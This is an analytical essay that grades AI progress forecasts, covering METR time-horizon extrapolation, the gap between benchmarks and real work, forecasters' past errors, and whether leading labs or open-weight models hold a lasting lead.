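Until August, the authors' forecasts relied heavily on METR's time horizon. To measure it, METR first times people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length. The curve can be written as

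P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)ᵇ has to equal 1/4. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours therefore has an 80% horizon of one hour. A smaller b means a flatter curve and a wider gap between the two.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon refers to the average success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

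### Extending the trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, gives OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and adds that the seven-month doubling time may have shortened since 2024. Forecasters extrapolate by counting the doublings between the current horizon and a target. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it takes 6.5 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, a model will reach a month of work about 46 months after o3's release, in early 2029. If each takes four months, the date is mid-2027.

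So far, the faster trend has been more accurate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do tasks that take a person about a work week. That is 22 times o3's horizon 17 months earlier, or one doubling about every four months. The seven-month trend would have given only about ten hours. METR has changed its tasks since the first paper, so the comparison is rough, but rounding can't explain a fourfold difference.

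Longer extrapolations depend on whether the doublings keep getting faster. Some forecasters expect this because an AI that could do any task a person can would, in a sense, have an infinite time horizon. Suppose the next doubling takes seven months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The total for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / 0.1 = 70 months.

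If each doubling takes only 5% less time than the last, the total is 140 months. It is hard to distinguish 5% from 10% using noisy data on a few models, yet the choice moves the date by almost six years. A METR note (2026) by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors makes the same criticism of the AI Futures Project's model. Changing only the setting for how quickly the doublings speed up moves the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

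A graphing mistake shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on the predicted curve. In February the AI Futures Project found that METR's 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace on the graph the group had published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the group's April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, the same measurements gave 1.04, meaning growth was slightly faster than the model implied.

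On the corrected curve, the 80% horizon reaches about three work weeks at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week is 1.6 doublings short of that. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, so Astra is nearly six months behind the curve, or more if its figure is for 50% success, as METR's headline figures usually are. In November 2026, models therefore could not yet do tasks as long as the scenario predicted, but they seemed to be about five months ahead of it in speeding up research, if METR's Anthropic study is right.

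### Benchmark tasks and real work

The most serious objection to these forecasts is that a horizon measured on tidy test tasks greatly overstates what AI can do in a real job. METR has said some of this itself. Its tasks are self-contained, well specified and can be scored by a computer, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of using automatic scoring. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen, and puts one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

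Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the measure provides almost no information about when AI will replace skilled workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. The objection about human times is stronger for any one model's horizon than for the trend. Because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, even a twofold error in the human times would barely change the doubling time if it affected all tasks equally. Errors confined to the longest tasks would matter more and could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR acknowledges that it has no human times for most of those tasks.

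In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam estimated the size of the gap using figures from inside Google and OpenAI. At 80% success, he puts the horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that failed because the instructions were unclear or the agent's tools broke. Estimates that extend METR's trend using Epoch AI's capabilities index are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI, and the scenario's are more than 100 times higher. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. A constant 100-fold gap would only delay a forecast, because seven doublings would close it.

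We can roughly check this using OpenAI's published success rates. Between March and October, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the two groups as 2.8-hour and 5.7-hour tasks, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, we can fit METR's curve to each month's rates.

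| Month | Steepness (b) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.0 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents got much better at long tasks, but according to the fitted curve they still failed too often on short ones for the 80% horizon to rise much. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve far below two hours. With only two points per month, this analysis is rough, but it suggests that Naam's conclusion depends heavily on his choice of 80%.

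Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds figures of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement since March may be because researchers changed which tasks they gave the agents.

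Tests that rely on expert judgment, such as Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own work, support the same conclusion. In a longer trial, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data, and they responded to negative feedback mostly by adding caveats. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample.

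### The forecasters' reply

Naam himself says that AI 2027 anticipated a gap between test tasks and real ones. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's human times are for people new to a project, and an expert who knows the code may need as little as a tenth as long. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, which seems likely, a task they do in two hours might take one of METR's contractors up to twenty. OpenAI's 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes would then equal up to 22 hours on METR's scale, within a factor of two of a work week. At the 80% horizon, the same correction would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold. Familiarity with the work could therefore explain much of the gap, though these figures use the largest correction, tenfold.

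Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also estimates that the gap is small. It puts the 50% horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies at a half to a third of METR's, and finds no sign that the difference is growing quickly. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it puts the horizon at about 20 times METR's. So METR's measure may be too low for some real work and too high for other work. The longer horizon on easily checked tasks favours the forecasters if AI research is mostly easy to check.

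They also point to revenue, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for models that only do well on benchmarks. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, and Anthropic is already far above that. Second Thoughts answered an earlier version of this argument, when OpenAI and Anthropic had about $60 billion in combined revenue. It argued that this was extraordinary for such a young technology, but still small compared with what AI would earn if it were as useful as its benchmark scores suggest.

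By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had stopped relying on time horizons alone, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. In their simplest model, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

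This avoids the problem of artificial tasks, but the estimates rely partly on employees' own reports of their productivity. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated a 4-fold coding speed-up. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, which METR thought was too low because people who expected to benefit from AI were less willing to take part. In later informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

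METR's own defence of the time horizon is more modest than most uses of it. Its author stands by the long-run rate of growth, but not by the horizon of any particular model. METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 95% range of under two hours to over twenty, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With the tasks it had in spring 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Some jobs are only worth automating at 98% reliability or more, but METR can't estimate a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 varied tasks at each length.

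That leaves open whether faster coding will lead to AI that can run research by itself, as the scenario requires. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and that its staff found none of them useful. At OpenAI, the researchers who handle the first stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

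## How the forecasting errors compare

The main forecasts so far have erred in both directions. In the table, "too slow" means AI moved faster than the forecasters expected, and "too fast" means the opposite.

| Date | Forecasters | Method | Range | Direction | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | Judgment | 10 years | Too fast | Chess champion about 30 years late |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Survey | About 34 years | Too slow | Putnam-level mathematics over 20 years early |
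| 2018–2025 | State of AI Report | Judgment | 1 year | Mixed | 33 of 69 predictions came true |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | Calculation from inputs | 5 years | Too slow | Training efficiency 65 times the projected level |
| 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | Contest | 1 year | Too slow | MATH score 38 points higher |
| 2022 | Jacob Steinhardt | Trend extrapolation | 1 year | Mixed | MATH and MMLU each off by about 3 points |
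| 2022 | Superforecasters | Contest | 2 to 3 years | Too slow | Average chance of 9.7% for four results that happened |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents, on benchmarks | Survey | 1 year | Mostly too slow | 10 points on average |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents, on revenue | Survey | 1 year | Too slow | Outcome 1.9 times the forecast |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents, on public concern | Survey | 1 year | Too fast | Forecast about 3 times the outcome |
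| April 2025 | Authors of *AI 2027* | Scenario | Under 1 year | Too fast | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| 2025 | Expert panel | Survey | 15 years | Too slow | 60% chance by 2040 of a prize problem apparently solved in 2026 |
| January 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | Trend extrapolation | 1 year | Too slow | Capabilities index about four months ahead |

The rows are not a ranking of forecasters, because the errors are in different units and the forecasts look different distances ahead. Cotra's forecast for 2026 looks far better than her 2020 report partly because she only had to predict one year ahead.

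### Errors by type of question

Forecasters have mostly underestimated test scores, but how much their forecasts have improved since 2021 depends on the measure. The median forecasts in Steinhardt's first contest missed by an average of 13.5 points across four benchmarks, and those in AI Digest's survey missed by 10. This small difference is due entirely to MATH, since the first contest's average error on the other three benchmarks was 5.5 points. Comparing expected gains with actual gains gives better evidence of improvement. The first contest's professional forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by 6 points, and they rose by 43. AI Digest's respondents expected an average rise of 33 points on the survey's four percentage-scored benchmarks, and the actual average was 40.

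Even enthusiasts' revenue forecasts have been too low. *AI 2027* forecast that the leading company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion. Todd may be an exception, because his median forecast for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $131 billion in late autumn.

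Forecasts of public concern about AI are the clearest case of overestimation. AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated it, although Lifland and colleagues wonder whether they chose the wrong survey question to measure it. Forecasts about messy work have also tended to be too fast. In its first grading, *AI 2027* did worst on how much AI would speed up research.

The commentator Richard Hanania thinks the prediction that AI will get much better very quickly has clearly come true, but the prediction that it will transform the world has not. The revenue figures don't fit this neatly, and neither does another result Todd reports from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 and the actual figure was 5.7%. Perhaps people are adopting AI faster than forecasters expected, but it is changing what they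 produce more slowly.

### Do experts always underestimate AI?

Todd's review found that almost everyone except company leaders underestimated AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026, but the longer record is more mixed. For example, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias in a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, based on the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The crowd had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When it was too optimistic, it was usually far off, with most results below its median forecast also falling below its 10th percentile.

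Prieto doubted that all these questions were really about AI progress. Those on computing power used a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference dates. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But Prieto also found no bias in 34 questions from an earlier Metaculus series.

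After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited the 2016 survey of researchers and judged their forecasts for 32 milestones "just right" overall. The researchers had expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred, and slower progress in language. The assessment would be less favorable now, because the largest errors were in mathematics and became visible only once AI could do the work.

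If someone predicts that AI will reach a milestone in 2050, we can find out that the date was too late as soon as AI reaches it, but we can't find out that the date was too early until 2050. This biases how people grade long-range forecasts. A review in 2026 will turn up underestimates of progress and very few overestimates, even if the forecasters made both equally often.

### Promises by company leaders

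AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September it had settled five and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building AI models, wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This had still not happened by November 2026, when none of six leading models could do a research organisation's work to the standard it expects of its staff.

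The other two misses are less clear. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. In January 2026 the head of the company's coding product said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). If Amodei's forecast was only about Anthropic, it was at most a few months late, but it was further off as a forecast for the whole industry. That same month Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, which makes January 2027 the later deadline. OpenAI's agents were completing less than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, so meeting that deadline would take very rapid progress.

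Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which was roughly right for programmers but wrong for most other workers. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as a miss. The AI Futures Project had made a similar claim in its own scenario, that coding AIs would work more like employees that year, and judged it fairly accurate. It cited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had more than $500 million in annualised revenue by September. Agents for consumers did much worse. Observer reports that web browsers with built-in agents from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to find users, and that a trial of shopping inside ChatGPT with Walmart gave poor results.

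Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding them only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. The two assessments differ partly because a prediction that comes true half a year late is a miss on a pass-or-fail scorecard but a small error when measured in time. The radiology forecast would still be wrong under Todd's rule, though, and a scorecard of the most attention-grabbing predictions is bound to include many bad ones.

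### Why the forecasts went wrong

Many forecasts erred by staying too close to an old starting point. A contestant who commented on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* recalled that Hypermind displayed current scores beside its questions, and suspected that this led less informed forecasters to predict lower scores. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable way to handle doubt, but it produces forecasts that are too low if the new trend continues. Zvi argues that many people who shortened their timelines in November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, should have done so months before, because the companies had already been describing the same pace.

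A starting point can also be too high. When *AI 2027* estimated how much AI was helping programmers, METR had not yet published its controlled trial on the question. Sarma and colleagues report that experienced developers in that trial took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Anyone relying on programmers' impressions in early 2025 would probably have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

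Forecasters also assumed that scores on hard tests would rise slowly. A test's difficulty shows how far models have to go, but very little about how fast they will improve. A reader of *AI Forecasting One Year In* pointed to LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH when the first contest opened, so a wide range of scores was plausible. Rapid gains are now common enough that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes tests meant to last for years becoming saturated in months.

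But forecasters can also overestimate how quickly models will improve on a hard test. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. An Epoch AI analyst expected models to score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025, and thought 75% a reasonable forecast because a model that could solve most of the graduate problems would score about that. The result was 40.7%. The analyst concluded that the three levels did not match how hard the problems were for models, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

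Errors in growth rates compound. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue growth in 2025 by a factor of 1.4, and repeating that error for three years would make a forecast too low by a factor of 2.7 (1.4³). The same error looks much smaller when measured in time, because at the actual rate, the growth they expected in a year would have taken about nine and a half months.

Benchmark scores add a complication, because they tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is shallow at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat near the top. In the simplest version, the odds of a correct answer multiply by the same factor in each period. If they triple every six months from a score of 2%, the scores are

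2%, 6%, 16%, 36%, 62%, 83%, 94%.

A forecaster who extends only the first step, a gain of about 4 points, in a straight line will predict 21% two years later, when the actual score will be 83%. Someone who extends the step from 36% to 62% will predict a score above 100% within a year. Todd says he made the first kind of mistake because he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

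Forecasters can know the shape of the curve without knowing where it will flatten. The record on SWE-bench Verified stopped at 81% in 2025, though the models Epoch AI had tested had between them solved 87% of the problems.

Finally, a measure can fail to reflect what it is meant to measure. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people target it. They cite a study in which GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. The share of code that AI writes has a similar problem, because it can reach almost 100% at a company whose engineers still decide what to build and check whether it works.

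The wording of a threshold can mislead forecasters in the same way. AI Digest's respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its danger rating for biological and similar weapons. Many argued that models would not invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the higher rating by helping people with basic training create a known kind of threat, and OpenAI's models later met that condition.

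### Elections, wars and AI

Superforecasters became known for forecasting world events, such as elections and wars. Many of these have a useful base rate, which is how often similar events happened before. Most situations also continue for another few months, so a forecaster can do well by starting near the base rate and adjusting only slightly when news arrives. Even in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change.

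The same habits work badly on a new AI benchmark because it has almost no history, its score can double several times in a year, and one company's release can raise the record by 40 points overnight. The company's staff may have known about that release for months.

Some direct evidence suggests that AI questions are harder. Metaculus gives a score of zero to a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible range, and higher scores are better. Its forecasts in the tournament that Prieto analysed averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A Metaculus employee objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on Metaculus. The forecasts beat an even spread about 70% of the time, but the employee noted that even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice would do so only two-thirds of the time.

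Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers know the subject but have little training in forecasting, that superforecasters are trained in forecasting but know less about the subject, and that no evidence yet shows how to weight the two groups. The results therefore don't justify simply replacing superforecasters with AI researchers. Skill at forecasting next year's scores also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting a vaguely defined event decades away.

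### Limits of track records

Related questions provide less evidence than their number suggests. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average says about as much about a forecaster's bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts would. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure, though not an extreme one), this comes to about 1.5. Even a hundred benchmarks would count for less than 1.7. The way to learn more is to wait for different years and different kinds of question.

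Agreement between methods can also reflect the forecaster's own judgment. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on coding speed-up, revenue and time horizon, independently gave him nearly the same answer. But he had guessed the main inputs to all three himself. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but that they may still have leaned toward what they already believed.

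The questions that people can grade are also an unusual sample. AI Digest had to drop a question about AI's ability to persuade people when OpenAI removed that category from its risk ratings. The AI Futures Project left one of its predictions about a Chinese company's computing power ungraded for lack of data. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marked three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and gave no verdict on the other four. The scorecard does list what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to skew the grades later.

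People hear more about successful forecasts than failed ones. If 200 people each write a scenario that has a 1% chance of proving mostly right, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that at least one succeeds, and that one will get the most readers. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay may owe part of its reputation to this effect. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his forecasting, because it had a large audience before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

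Some forecasters have money at stake. A company leader who predicts rapid progress is also describing a product to investors and customers. Companies can also influence the measurements. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the contributing mathematicians learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena leaderboard that differed substantially from the one it released. Employment can also keep informed people quiet. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel to his 2021 essay, but OpenAI hired him and, according to Astral Codex Ten, he was limited in what he could publicly speculate about while he worked there.

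Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving and became a schedule for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. An optimistic AI forecast can likewise help make itself true by attracting money and staff.

A frightening forecast might do the reverse, if it leads governments or companies to slow down. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has dealt with this by giving dates that assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If someone slows AI down and milestones come late, graders will have to estimate when the milestones would otherwise have arrived.

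## The prediction that one company would pull ahead

In a spring 2023 pitch deck obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* describes the plan behind this prediction. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded two years earlier, hoped to raise $5 billion over the next two years. It planned to spend $1 billion on a model called Claude-next, ten times as powerful as any existing model, and expected such models to begin automating large parts of the economy.

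People raising money have a reason to say that latecomers will lose, but Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, who weren't selling anything, reached a similar conclusion the same year.

### Why one producer might win

Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many different uses. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable ones tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

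The argument starts with costs. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and serving one more user costs very little by comparison. If training costs F, each user costs c to serve and there are n users, the average cost per user is

F/n + c.

If two companies each spend the $1 billion that Anthropic planned to spend, and each user costs $5 a year to serve (an invented figure), the average cost per user is $105 for a company with 10 million users and $15 for one with 100 million. At a price of $20, the larger company makes a profit, but the smaller one loses $85 on every user.

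The larger company can spend its profits on the next model, so whoever attracts the most users first has an advantage in building it. Vipra and Korinek thought this first-mover advantage was large, though a company has to continue spending on products, marketing and distribution to keep it. Newcomers also struggle to find enough skilled staff, data and computing power, and existing companies' intellectual property may block them. A company that already makes one foundation model can also make others for different uses more cheaply than separate companies can.

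Vipra and Korinek thought the market might settle on one leading producer or a small number, and they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. A year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), they described competition among the leading companies as fierce, but still thought economies of scale might concentrate the market in future.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that open-weight models would fade because unpublished training methods would give the leading American companies a lasting advantage. He therefore wanted those companies to guard their methods and models much more closely.

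In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company is only three to nine months ahead, but it uses AI to speed up its own research. If research runs ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old speed.

### The opposite forecast

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, expected nobody to keep a lead. In early April 2023 he published a document inside the company titled "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", as Fortune (2023) reported after it leaked. Warren Buffett uses "moat" to mean a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in the newsletter SemiAnalysis and said they disagreed with it.

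Sernau was reacting to how quickly hobbyists and academics had improved LLaMA, a language model from Meta, in the month after someone leaked it in early March. Many of them used low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a compact set of changes to a model instead of retraining all of it. These changes can be thousands of times smaller than a full update and cost about $100 to make. People can also stack one set on top of another, so everyone's improvements accumulate, while a company that retrains a giant model from scratch loses its earlier refinements. Secrecy couldn't protect Google, because its researchers kept leaving for other companies. Sernau concluded that open models would eventually overtake OpenAI's unless OpenAI became more open, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

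Sernau's evidence that open models had nearly caught up was weak. The open model Vicuna had seemed to match Google's Bard when GPT-4 judged the answers, a method he called suspect. In a test of another open model, Koala, people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, but ChatGPT was still slightly ahead. Neither test compared an open model with GPT-4, the best model at the time. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4 led Vicuna, then the top open model, by 174 points on the Arena leaderboard in May 2023. A model with that lead should win about 73 of every 100 votes between the two.

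### A closer race at the top

The leading companies have stayed much closer together than forecasts of a lasting lead implied. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in early 2026, it put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader objected that the group hadn't said which company was leading, and argued that different companies were ahead in different areas, so it might no longer make sense to speak of a leader.

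The Arena ratings give a longer history. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the standard chess formula puts its chance of winning a vote at

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The table applies this to the gaps that Stanford HAI reports.

| Date | Comparison | Lead in points | Votes won per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI over Google | 205 | 76 |
| May 2023 | Best closed model over best open one | 174 | 73 |
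| August 2024 | Best closed model over best open one | 7 | 51 |
| 2025 edition of the report | First model over fourth | about 97 | 64 |
| March 2026 | First company over fourth | 22 | 53 |
| March 2026 | Best closed model over best open one | 49 | 57 |

In March 2026 the top four companies by Arena rating were Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Stanford HAI also gives some rating gaps as percentages, such as 3.4% for the 49 points between the best closed and open models, but the scale's zero is arbitrary, so the percentages mean little. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can raise their ratings by training on Arena-style data.

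The leading model has changed often. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) describes six weeks in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 quickly overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after its chief executive reportedly declared a "code red".

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar history. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led it in April 2026 with a score of 159. According to Epoch AI (2026), the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 157, 156 and 155, and each of the four scores had an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro's updated score. ProPakistani (2026) notes that Anthropic had not led the index since June 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that OpenAI was back in front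 by July with GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the record from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top.

Even the previous leader differs by index. Fable 5.2 took Epoch AI's record from OpenAI, but on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, it passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

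Even if Vipra and Korinek are right about costs, a monopoly need not follow. A second company's training run duplicates the first, but a large enough market can pay for both. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of about $131 billion would pay for several runs, even if each cost ten times what Anthropic had planned to spend on Claude-next.

The fixed cost also protects a company only against rivals trying to match its newest model, because matching an older one gets cheaper every year. Anthropic expected Claude-next to need about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. That was roughly a quarter of the computation used to train GPT-4, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-4 scored 126.

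### How far behind open models are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measures the lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open model on an Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score, and by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so small changes in it are hard to interpret. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

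Other measures put the lag at anywhere from three to seven months.

| Measure | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | about 4 months |
| Length of task completed | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
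| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | about 3 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its findings on the general index, furniture and cybersecurity. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, derived the figure for task length from METR's data, and *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, summarises the method.

Mozilla also estimated that the task length open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, in summer 2027, and then take the lead. Their 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' pace, and they gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5). A small error in either growth rate would change that date substantially. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief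 technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

A better reason to doubt that open models will overtake closed ones soon is that public test scores seem to make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the test questions are public but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its scores on popular benchmarks were close to those of the best closed models. But it was far behind in mathematics and on an independent British test of hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

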